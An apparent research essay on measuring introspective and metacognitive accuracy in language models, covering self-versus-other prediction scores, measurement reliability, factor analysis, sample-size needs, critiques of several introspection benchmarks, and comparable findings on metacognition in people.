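Subtracting $d'$ from meta-$d'$ works badly as a correction for task performance. Dividing by $d'$, which gives the M-ratio, is better but overcorrects slightly. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) gives the example of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. Their meta-$d'$ is zero, so the difference is $-d'$, and the better they are at the task, the worse they appear to be at judging their answers. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using data from people. From the hardest to the easiest condition, the five uncorrected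 measures rose by between 1.3 and 3.0 standard deviations on average, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18 and the difference between meta-$d'$ and $d'$ fell by 0.58.

The M-ratio was designed for tasks with two possible answers, but many language model benchmarks offer four or leave the answer open. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, which Guggenmos warns inflates the ratio because it is easy to be more confident about easy questions. The inflation could differ between models, since questions that vary widely in difficulty for one may all be easy for another. A battery should therefore use two-option questions of similar difficulty. Guggenmos recommends aiming for about 80% correct, so models of very unequal ability would need different questions.

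### Comparing a model with an outsider

Even an unbiased score may reflect information that was available to anyone. To remove it, researchers can have another model answer the same questions about the first model and subtract:

self-versus-other score = accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

The method comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without reasoning in writing first. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour. They tested both models on questions from datasets not used in training. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger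 model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's.

Because each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of training data probably can't either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o to behave more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just repeating facts learned in the earlier training. But the trained skill mostly did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge.

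One of their negative results shows why accuracy alone is misleading. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama's self-versus-other score was therefore −2.0 points, compared with +16.7 on the main test, where its accuracy was much lower.

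The score also depends on the choice of outsider. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. The study used pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and a near-copy with an error, and measured how much more probability each model assigned to one than to the other. It then asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly the model favoured either answer. It correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

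If models have privileged access, a model's answers should fit its own probabilities better than its similarity to other models would predict. In regression form,

$$r_{AB} = a + b \cdot \text{similarity}_{AB} + c \cdot \text{same}_{AB}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities, and $\text{same}_{AB}$ is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make $c$ positive. Song and colleagues found no such effect. With similarity held constant, the correlations were actually about 0.05 higher for unrelated models, and for different models from the same family, than for a model with itself. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, also found no advantage.

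This is a serious problem for the simple self-versus-other score, since Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity and their models came from different families. But it does not overturn their result. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. In the grammar experiment, no correlation exceeded 0.25 even within a single model, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

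Later evidence is also mixed. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model is no better than an outside model at inferring its own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) when both see the same text. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training a different model to explain it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Even a real advantage need not involve self-monitoring. Lindsey attributes this advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and does not think it shows any explicit awareness of its processing.

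Similarity between models could also create a false general factor. If a sample contains six models from one family and one from another, the lone model has no close relative to act as the outsider, so its self-versus-other scores will tend to be too high on every test. Several such models would make the tests correlate even without any introspection. Each model in the sample therefore needs an equally close relative for comparison.

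The outsider can also be a classifier that sees only the input, like those that Singh and colleagues used. In one task they re-examined, models had to predict how strongly they held two competing beliefs, one learned in training (for example, that the capital of France is Paris) and one claimed in the prompt (that it is Rome). The true values came from the models' activations and fell into three classes. Gemma 3 27B predicted the class for the learned belief correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the raw word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The classifier may have trained on more examples than the 30 that Gemma saw, but its result shows that the names alone contained enough information to predict the class at least as well as Gemma did.

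Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues suspected that models merely notice that something is odd. To test this, they added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the usual test, often reported an injection on these trials too. When they added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

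Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes a model's internal states, so the models may detect a real change and be confused about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know where its states came from. Because there are two possible explanations, researchers should report two separate scores, one $d'$ for injections against normal trials and another for injections against manipulated prompts. High scores on both would still not prove self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large, and its reports would be just as accurate.

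### How measurement error weakens correlations

Every score includes some error, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores across models that is not due to error. If that variance is 1 and error accounts for 0.2 of it, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers can estimate reliability by correlating scores from two halves of the same test (split-half reliability) or from two occasions (test-retest reliability).

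Rahnev's results for people show that split-half reliability can be much higher than test-retest reliability. The average split-half correlation for the 17 measures was 0.424 with 50 trials, 0.861 with 100 and 0.965 with 400. But when 70 people took the same test on different days, the reliability of the M-ratio was only 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers was more reliable, reaching 0.75 with 400 trials, but it depends heavily on how well people did the task. Guggenmos also found lower split-half correlations in a larger collection of studies, at most about 0.6 for the M-ratio below 400 trials. Rahnev used three datasets and analysed one level of difficulty at a time, which may explain part of the gap.

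If researchers switch off random sampling and run the same test twice on language models with fixed weights, they get the same answers and an apparent reliability of 1. This does not show that the models would rank similarly on new questions. A useful retest changes the questions and their wording, particularly because Lederman and Mahowald found that detection depended heavily on the prompt.

Low reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are. Independent errors widen the spread of both scores but add nothing to their tendency to rise and fall together, so

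$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.48. If their reliabilities are 0.42, which is the M-ratio's reliability across different days, it will be about 0.25. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of narrow channels when the models' underlying abilities are closely related. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but also magnifies any chance error in the observed one.

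The formula fails if the two scores share errors. For example, the M-ratio's denominator is $d'$, which measures performance on the task. An unlucky run of questions that lowers $d'$ will also raise the M-ratio, so the two will appear negatively related. Guggenmos avoids this by calculating the two scores from separate halves of the data.

Self-versus-other scores have a worse problem because they are differences. Take a self score and an other score that each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and that correlate at 0.6 across models. A correlation of this size is plausible, since some models are easier for everyone to predict. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The errors do not cancel, so they contribute 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is half of the total. In general, when the two variances are equal,

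$$\text{reliability of the difference} = \frac{\text{average reliability} - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the observed correlation between the two scores. Here it is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Suppose two introspective tests both use such differences, and the true correlation between the differences is 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. With 21 models, the number Song and colleagues tested, the 95% confidence interval around 0.3 runs from about −0.15 to 0.65, so a fairly strong link between the two abilities would be hard to distinguish from none.

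A close relative of the model is the fairest outsider to compare it with, but also gives the noisiest score. The same things tend to be easy for both models to predict, so the self and other scores will correlate more strongly. If the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the reliabilities stay at 0.8, the reliability of the difference between the scores falls to 0.2.

Asking more questions would greatly reduce measurement error, and it is much cheaper with language models than with people. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, asking nearly five times as many questions of the same kind would raise the reliability of each score from 0.8 to 0.95, and the reliability of the difference from 0.5 to about 0.83. The measured correlation between the two tests would then be about 0.5, compared with a true correlation of 0.6.

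## From a table of scores to a factor model

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between the columns. Six tests give 15 correlations, one for each pair, which researchers arrange in a square grid called a correlation matrix. They then ask how few factors can reproduce these correlations, and whether any single factor is related to all six tests.

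Suppose three of the six tests measure confidence and three measure how well models detect injected concepts. Two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.5, and two tests of different kinds correlate at 0.2. Every correlation is positive, but this could be true whether the models have one capacity or two.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

A correlation matrix has as many eigenvalues as there are tests. The first is the variance captured by the best weighted sum of the scores, the second is the variance captured by the best weighted sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They add up to the number of tests, so they average 1. In the example, the six eigenvalues are 2.6, 1.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

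An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. This works badly in small samples, because the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 even when the tests have nothing in common. With ten models and two unrelated tests, the correlation averages about 0.27 in absolute value by chance, so the largest eigenvalue averages about 1.27.

Parallel analysis is a fairer standard. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and tests, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random tables. For 85 models and six tests, the first two random eigenvalues average roughly 1.4 and 1.2, so the example, whose second eigenvalue is 1.4, would yield two factors. With ten models, the random eigenvalues spread much further apart, and a second eigenvalue of 1.4 would no longer be large enough to keep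 a second factor.

Exploratory factor analysis then estimates how strongly each test loads on each factor. With two or more factors, the researcher can rotate them, which changes the loadings but not the correlations they predict. In one solution for the example, the first factor has a loading of 0.59 on all six tests and looks like a general factor, while the second separates the two kinds of test. In another, the confidence tests load at 0.71 on one factor, the injection tests load at 0.71 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.4. Both solutions fit perfectly. Researchers usually prefer the second solution because each test loads on only one factor, but that simplicity is not evidence against a general capacity.

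Some studies of language models use principal component analysis instead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why its components should not be treated as capabilities. The method is designed to account for all the variance in the scores, so it has no separate term for errors that affect only one test, such as those caused by an oddly worded instruction. A factor model assigns those errors to the individual test and keeps them out of the factor.

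### Comparing one factor with several

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests may load on which factors, fixes the other loadings at zero, and checks how well the result fits. Three structures are worth comparing here. In the one-factor model, every test depends on the same factor. In the correlated-factor model, each kind of test has its own factor, and these factors may correlate. The bifactor model has a general factor behind every test and a separate group factor for each kind, all uncorrelated with one another. The best versions of these models for the six-test example look like this:

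| Model | Loadings | Predicted correlation, same kind | Predicted correlation, different kinds | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.57 on the factor | 0.32 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.71 on the test's own factor; factors correlate at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Bifactor | 0.45 on the general factor, 0.55 on the group factor | 0.50 | 0.20 | 12 |

The one-factor model fails because it predicts the same correlation for every pair of tests. The other two models reproduce the data exactly. In the bifactor model, tests of the same kind share both factors, which gives 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.50. Tests of different kinds share only the general factor, which gives 0.45² = 0.20. No amount of data of this form could show whether the language models have one general capacity plus two specialised ones, or two related capacities.

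Adding a third kind of test doesn't help much, because a general factor with three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations between kinds. With four kinds, there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the general factor can fail to fit them. A battery meant to test for a general factor should therefore cover at least four kinds of internal state, with several tests of each.

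The bifactor model also has an unfair advantage because it estimates 12 values from only 15 correlations, which leaves plenty of room to fit noise. When the factors correlate positively, it can always fit at least as well as the correlated-factor model. Common measures of fit are designed to correct for this. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the number of correlations minus the number of estimated values. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the tests are unrelated. According to Kearns, an RMSEA of at most 0.10 and a CFI of at least 0.90 are usually considered acceptable, and 0.06 and 0.95 excellent. Models fitted to small samples often fall short of these standards. For example, a three-factor model that Burnell and colleagues fitted to ordinary benchmark scores from 29 language models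 had an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70.

### What counts as a subject

In psychology, each row of the table is a person. With language models, a row could be a separately trained model, a new version of an older model, a checkpoint saved partway through training, or a single model playing a particular character, and the question being studied depends on which of these is used.

Checkpoints are plentiful, but they can produce a spurious general factor. Among children aged 4 to 12, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. In the same way, any two abilities that improve during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if they rely on separate mechanisms. Checkpoints can show whether two abilities appear at the same stage of training, but not whether finished models that are good at one tend to be good at the other.

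Including several versions of one model causes a milder form of the problem. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a wide range of abilities and counted Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, with and without extended reasoning. The two versions can differ in interesting ways, but any peculiarity they share enters the correlations twice.

Personas are the easiest subjects to produce. A researcher could ask one model to play a thousand people, some of them self-aware and some not, and soon have a thousand rows. But every row would come from the same weights, and a factor found across personas might reflect what the model learned in training about which human traits go together. Realistic correlations are also weak evidence of what produced them. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of language models as survey respondents, included a baseline that used no language model, only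 a formula that preserved the statistical pattern of the survey data. This baseline reproduced the correlations and reliability better than every language model did.

Separately trained models are the best subjects for testing whether introspective accuracy is general, but Kearns doubts that language models form a "population" in the usual sense. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and models change so quickly that factors found one year may not appear the next. Models also differ enormously in size, which affects almost every score and can easily be mistaken for a capability.

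### How many models are enough

For a correlation $r$, the number of models needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Arctanh stretches the scale of correlations so that their sampling error is roughly the same for weak and strong correlations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists. For $r = 0.3$, arctanh gives 0.31, and the formula shows that 85 models are needed. With ten models, the chance of detecting such a correlation is only about 13%.

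Even with 85 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.09 to 0.48. Measurement error increases the number of models needed. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.24, and detecting it would take about 134 models.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. They often share an architecture, training data and a developer's views on how a model should talk about itself. If a developer trains all its models to express doubt, each additional model adds little information beyond the first.

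The standard correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the average number of observations in a cluster and $\rho$ is how similar they are. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) applied the correction to 8,830 responses from Gemini models to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt resembled one another only slightly, with $\rho = 0.171$, but the design effect was 5.15 and the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. The confidence intervals in that audit should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

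For a table of models, the clusters are families. A correlation is an average of products, so $\rho$ measures how similar those products are within a family. Suppose family membership explains 70% of the variance on each of two tests, and the family differences on one test are unrelated to those on the other. Then $\rho$ = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With 17 families of five models each, the design effect is 2.96, so the 85 models give about as much information as 29 independent ones. Matching 85 independent models would take about 250 models from families like these.

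Correcting for model families is unreliable when there are few families. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and puts the false positive rate for panels of 11 to 20 models at 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. That calculation treats each model as its own cluster, so grouping the models into families would leave fewer clusters.

Adding more models from public collections helps less than the size of those collections suggests. Kearns used a leaderboard with 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac, who analysed an earlier edition, reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. Eighty-five fully independent models may not exist, so a study of introspection should include as many families as possible and only a few models from each.

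The analysis should also check whether any one developer's models drive the result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) fitted five factors to questionnaire responses from 25 models by 17 developers, then repeated the analysis with each developer left out in turn. It compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. If a general factor of introspective accuracy disappeared whenever the Claude models were left out, it would reflect something particular to Claude rather than language models in general.

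### Introspect-Bench: ten models and four tasks

*Me, Myself, and π* provides a small table to try this on. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- *K-th word*: the model predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the second, without writing the answer first.
- *CoT prediction*: the model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought", or CoT).
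- *Paraphrase*: the model reads a text and picks which of several similar prompts produced it.
- *Heads-Up*: the model guesses a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

The paper lists scores for ten named models. The following correlations are new calculations from those scores, not figures from the paper:

| | K-th word | CoT prediction | Paraphrase | Heads-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
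| **K-th word** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| **CoT prediction** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| **Paraphrase** | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.30 |
| **Heads-Up** | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.30 | 1 |

*Me, Myself, and π* concludes that the benchmark captures "genuinely distinct capabilities", because models that do well on one task do not reliably do well on the others. It points out that no model leads on every task. Llama 3.3 70B is best at K-th word and CoT prediction, Grok 4.1 Fast at paraphrase, and GPT-4o at Heads-Up. But different models would usually lead on different tasks even if the tasks had a lot in common, with every pair correlated at 0.5.

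The correlations are too imprecise to support the claim. For K-th word and CoT prediction, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about −0.11 to 0.88, so the two abilities could be unrelated or strongly correlated. For CoT prediction and paraphrase, the interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.62 to 0.64. All three intervals are consistent with a true correlation of 0.6 between each pair of these tasks.

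There is no good evidence of a general factor either. The first eigenvalue is 1.82, so one weighted sum of the four test scores captures 45% of the variance, but random tables of this size often give a share that large. The six squared correlations between the tests add up to 0.58, which is less than the 0.67 expected on average if the tests were unrelated.

Single models also have a large influence on the correlations. Grok scored 60.69% on paraphrase, and the next best model scored 47.12%. Removing Grok raises the correlation between CoT prediction and paraphrase from 0.01 to 0.51, and the correlation between paraphrase and Heads-Up from −0.30 to 0.33. Removing Hermes 4 405B, which came last on both K-th word and CoT prediction, lowers the correlation between those two tasks from 0.56 to 0.26. Six of the ten models come from Google or OpenAI, so there are fewer than ten independent data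 points.

### Scores near the ceiling or the floor

Heads-Up was too easy to separate the models well. All ten scored between 91.02% and 99.18%, and the paper acknowledges that it is the least discriminative task. Near the ceiling, large differences in ability produce small differences in scores. Halving a model's errors raises a score of 60% to 80%, but a score of 98% only to 99%. The three negative correlations with Heads-Up are the table's best evidence for distinct capabilities, but they come from the task least able to separate the models.

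The paraphrase task may have had the opposite problem. The paper's description of the task mentions five candidate prompts, but its wording of the question offers three. With three candidates, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the two lowest scores were about 36%. Scores this close to chance are mostly luck, as on Ferrara's test, where every model was at chance.

Researchers can stretch the ends of the scale. Kearns uses a transformation based on

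$$\log\left(\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{score}}\right)$$

which turns equal steps in ability into roughly equal steps in the result. But it also magnifies the error in scores near either end, and cannot handle a model that scores at or below chance. Making the task harder or easier works better, because it yields new information about how the models differ.

### Whether the scores measure self-prediction

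A more basic problem with the Introspect-Bench table is that its ten rows may not contain self-prediction scores. The correlations above leave out another row, labelled "Self Introspection", which lists 68.69% for CoT prediction and 39.07% for paraphrase. The study used eleven models, the ten named in the table and GLM-4 32B. If the named rows were self-prediction scores and the "Self Introspection" row were the average for all eleven models, GLM-4 would need to have scored 131% on CoT prediction and −4% on paraphrase.

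The named rows may instead show how well models predict one another. Every named model's K-th word score is a multiple of 1/500, while the score in the extra row, 54.55%, is 300/550. These fractions fit a design in which each named row covered 50 questions for each of ten pairings with other models, and the extra row covered 50 questions for each of the eleven models predicting itself. This is only an inference from the numbers, but if it is correct, the correlations between the named rows cannot show whether introspective accuracy is general.

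The study did collect what a better analysis needs, since it had models predict both themselves and each other on every task. To compare models overall, it adjusted each score for how good the predicting model was in general and how predictable the other model was. In a simplified form, model A's advantage at predicting itself is

A's score on itself − A's average as predictor − A's average as target + overall average

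If model A predicts itself correctly 60% of the time, averages 50% as a predictor and 45% as a target, and the overall average is 48%, its advantage is 13 points. The paper averaged the four tasks together before calculating this advantage. Calculating it separately for each task would give every model four scores that come closer to measuring introspection. The correlations between those scores would address whether introspective accuracy forms a single factor, although eleven models would still be far too few to answer that question.

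### Larger batteries

Li and colleagues' benchmark covers 15 abilities in four groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Most of the abilities correlated positively with the overall score, but two correlated negatively. These were listing the facts used to solve a problem and giving the same answer to repeated questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?"

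Correlating a part with the total exaggerates how much the parts have in common. If the 15 abilities were unrelated and varied equally between models, each would still have a correlation of between 0.24 and 0.32 with the total, because the total includes it.

Across the 18 models, the standard deviation was between 6.8 and 9.6 points for the four group scores and 6.5 for their average. Averaging four unrelated scores would have reduced it to about 4, so the groups must correlate with one another at roughly 0.4 to 0.7 on average. These models therefore differ along some common dimension, whereas Li and colleagues take the figures to mean that no single group dominates the differences between models. Because the benchmark includes planning and knowledge of cultural norms, it cannot show that the common dimension is introspective.

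Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, stays closer to the subject. He gave 20 models 524 questions from six areas, including learning, attention and social cognition. After each answer, he asked the model whether it wanted to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. His main measure is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

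A model that withdraws 45% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones has a delta of 40 points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them has a delta of zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in each of five areas, even though it got every scored answer right in four of them.

The withdraw delta is easy to understand, but it depends on how readily a model withdraws answers as well as on how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model with a $d'$ of 1 has a delta of 38 points if its threshold is neutral, but only about 13 if it withdraws just 2% of its right answers. Cacioli classes models with deltas of at least 15 points as selectively sensitive, so two models with the same $d'$ could be classed differently.

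The delta is also unreliable for models that make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta, 39.4 points, helped by a delta of 93.0 in executive function. It answered 97.7% of the 88 questions in that area correctly, so it gave only two wrong answers and must have withdrawn both. If it had kept one of them, its delta for that area would have dropped to 43, and its average over the five areas would have fallen by 10 points, from first place to fourth. Cacioli gave each question to each model only once, so there is no repeat test to show how stable these scores are.

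The battery's most relevant result for a general factor compares retrospective monitoring (judging an answer afterwards) with prospective regulation (deciding beforehand how to approach a question). In the regulation task, the model could answer directly for full credit if correct, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Across the 20 models, the withdraw delta correlated at 0.17 with the share of questions answered directly (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). Cacioli accepts that this does not establish independence, and relies more on individual cases such as Sonnet, which judged its answers well afterwards but answered 98.6% of the questions directly.

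However, the share of questions a model answers directly is not an accuracy score, because it doesn't show whether the model asked for help on the right questions. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit on this task, so it was usually right when it answered, and asking for more hints at half credit would mostly have lowered its score. Cacioli treats its choices as a lack of regulation, but they could equally reflect a correct judgement that it did not need help. A better measure would compare how often a model asks for help on questions it would get wrong with how often it asks on questions it would get right.

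A high rate of direct answers counts as weak regulation, so this rate should correlate negatively with monitoring if good monitors are also good regulators. The correlation is positive for raw scores but −0.14 when the models are ranked. This change of sign suggests that a few extreme models strongly affect the raw-score correlation. DeepSeek R1, which declined 98.6% of the questions, is an obvious candidate.

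This single-author preprint therefore leaves open whether the two abilities go together. Its public data could support a more direct test, because each model has a withdraw delta in several areas. Correlating those deltas across models would show whether a model that spots its mistakes in one area also spots them in others. But the 20 models come from only six developers, and models from the same developer can behave alike. Five models kept almost all their answers in every area, whether right or wrong, and four of those five were the only Gemini models in the battery.

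## Findings on the same question in people

Psychologists have long tested whether people who are good at judging their own answers in one area are also good at it in others. They can recruit hundreds of unrelated people, which gives them a large advantage over researchers who study language models. Usually they give everyone the same few tasks and ask for a confidence rating after each answer. They then correlate people's metacognitive efficiency (how well confidence tracks accuracy, controlling for task performance) between tasks.

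The early results conflicted. Across the nineteen experiments available by 2018, the average correlation between people's metacognition scores on different tasks was 0.27. The average was 0.55 in the nine experiments that compared perceptual tasks with one another, but only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.21) in the ten that compared perception with memory. These results suggest that metacognitive accuracy is related across perceptual tasks but not between perception and memory. However, many of the studies had only a few dozen participants and they scored metacognition in different ways, so they could easily have missed a weak correlation.

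### Four tasks and 181 people

Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks of 40 questions each. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question, then rated their confidence from 0% (a guess) to 100%.

In the episodic memory task, participants studied 40 pairs of unrelated words, then picked which of two words had been paired with a given word. The semantic memory task tested general knowledge, such as which painter is the main representative of Cubism. In the visual task, participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. In the executive function task, they saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, added up the numbers and remembered the letters, so the right answer was 14AN.

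The researchers estimated the correlations in efficiency in two ways:

| Pair of tasks | Plain correlation | Hierarchical estimate | 95% interval for the hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and semantic | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Visual and executive | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.89 |
| Episodic and executive | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Episodic and semantic | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
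| Semantic and executive | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
| Visual and episodic | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

With the hierarchical method, five of the six intervals exclude zero. Skill at the tasks cannot easily explain this, because performance on the visual and semantic tasks was almost uncorrelated (−0.08), yet this pair has the highest correlation in efficiency.

A single factor fits the hierarchical estimates of the correlations between tasks fairly well. In a new calculation, loadings of 0.87 for the visual task, 0.73 for semantic memory, 0.71 for executive function and 0.48 for episodic memory reproduce all six correlations to within about 0.14. However, the battery had only one perceptual task, so it could not have revealed a separate cluster of perceptual tasks.

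Mazancieux and colleagues had preregistered a different analysis, which scored metacognition with the AUROC. They switched to the hierarchical analysis after collecting the data because the AUROC depends on how well people do the task. This is a good reason, and they disclosed the change, but the switch makes the result more exploratory than the preregistration suggests.

### Why hierarchical estimation raises the correlations

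The simple method calculates an efficiency score for each person on each task, then correlates the scores across tasks. With only 40 questions per task, much of the spread in these scores is noise, which weakens the correlations.

The hierarchical method treats each person's score as an imprecise estimate. It assumes that people's true efficiencies on each task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and uses everyone's answers at once to estimate the centre and width of each curve and the correlations between them. It also predicts how much scores would scatter by chance over 40 questions, so it can separate this scatter from real differences between people. The correlation is then the tendency of efficiencies to rise and fall together, divided by the real spread alone, which makes it higher than if it were divided by the larger total spread.

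The average correlation over the six pairs rises from 0.15 to 0.48. If the higher value is right, the formula for how measurement error weakens correlations implies that the plain scores had a reliability of about 0.15 / 0.48 = 0.31. This is plausible because it lies between the split-half and different-day reliabilities that Rahnev found with 50 trials.

The correction makes the estimates less certain. The interval for the visual and semantic tasks runs from 0.36 to 0.94, so the link could be moderate or almost perfect. When Mazancieux and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it recovered the true correlations better than the plain method with 40 trials and about equally well with 400. But they built the simulated data from the correlations they had just estimated, so this test does not show how often the method finds a correlation where none exists. In a 2023 review, *Towards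 a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues accept that hierarchical estimation can inflate correlations.

### Ceilings, question types and mixed causes

*Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a 2026 pilot study, reanalysed the Grenoble data and found substantial ceiling effects, missing confidence ratings and accuracy inflated by the two-answer format. The ceiling effect seems most serious on the executive function task. The average $d'$ there was 2.58, or about 90% correct, so a typical participant made around four mistakes. Their efficiency score therefore depended heavily on how confident they felt about those four wrong answers.

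The objection about ceiling effects weakens some of the correlations more than others. A ceiling is unlikely to have produced the strongest correlation, between the visual and semantic tasks, because people were right only about 68% and 72% of the time on them. In the pilot study, researchers redesigned the tasks for a future large study, but the pilot's samples were too small to test whether metacognition is general.

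In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018) suspected that the earlier conflict came from the type of question. People answering a forced-choice memory question pick which of two patterns they have seen before, while those answering a yes-or-no question say whether they have seen a single pattern before. The researchers ran three online experiments with 100 people each, using clusters of circles for both a visual and a memory task. They adjusted the difficulty throughout to keep people at about 75% correct.

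Efficiency on the two tasks correlated at 0.31 when both used forced choice, 0.07 when only the memory task used yes-or-no questions, and 0.09 when both tasks did. Matching the question types was therefore not enough to produce a correlation. Lee and colleagues suggest that "no" answers weaken the correlation because it is hard to judge how sure to be that something was absent.

The evidence for an effect of question type is fairly weak. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.039), and the difference between the first and third experiments is slightly smaller. Still, Mazancieux and colleagues used forced choice throughout, so their result may not extend to other kinds of question.

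People can have low efficiency for different reasons. Shekhar (2023) compared models of how confidence arises, using three large perceptual experiments. In the model that did best overall, random noise affects confidence without affecting the answer, and confidence depends on how visible the stimulus was as well as on the evidence for the answer. Two people with the same M-ratio could therefore have inaccurate confidence for different reasons. If the noise were common to all tasks but the weight given to visibility were not, correlating M-ratios would understate how general the noise is. *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings* similarly argues that the process behind confidence ratings may be more general than correlations between tasks suggest.

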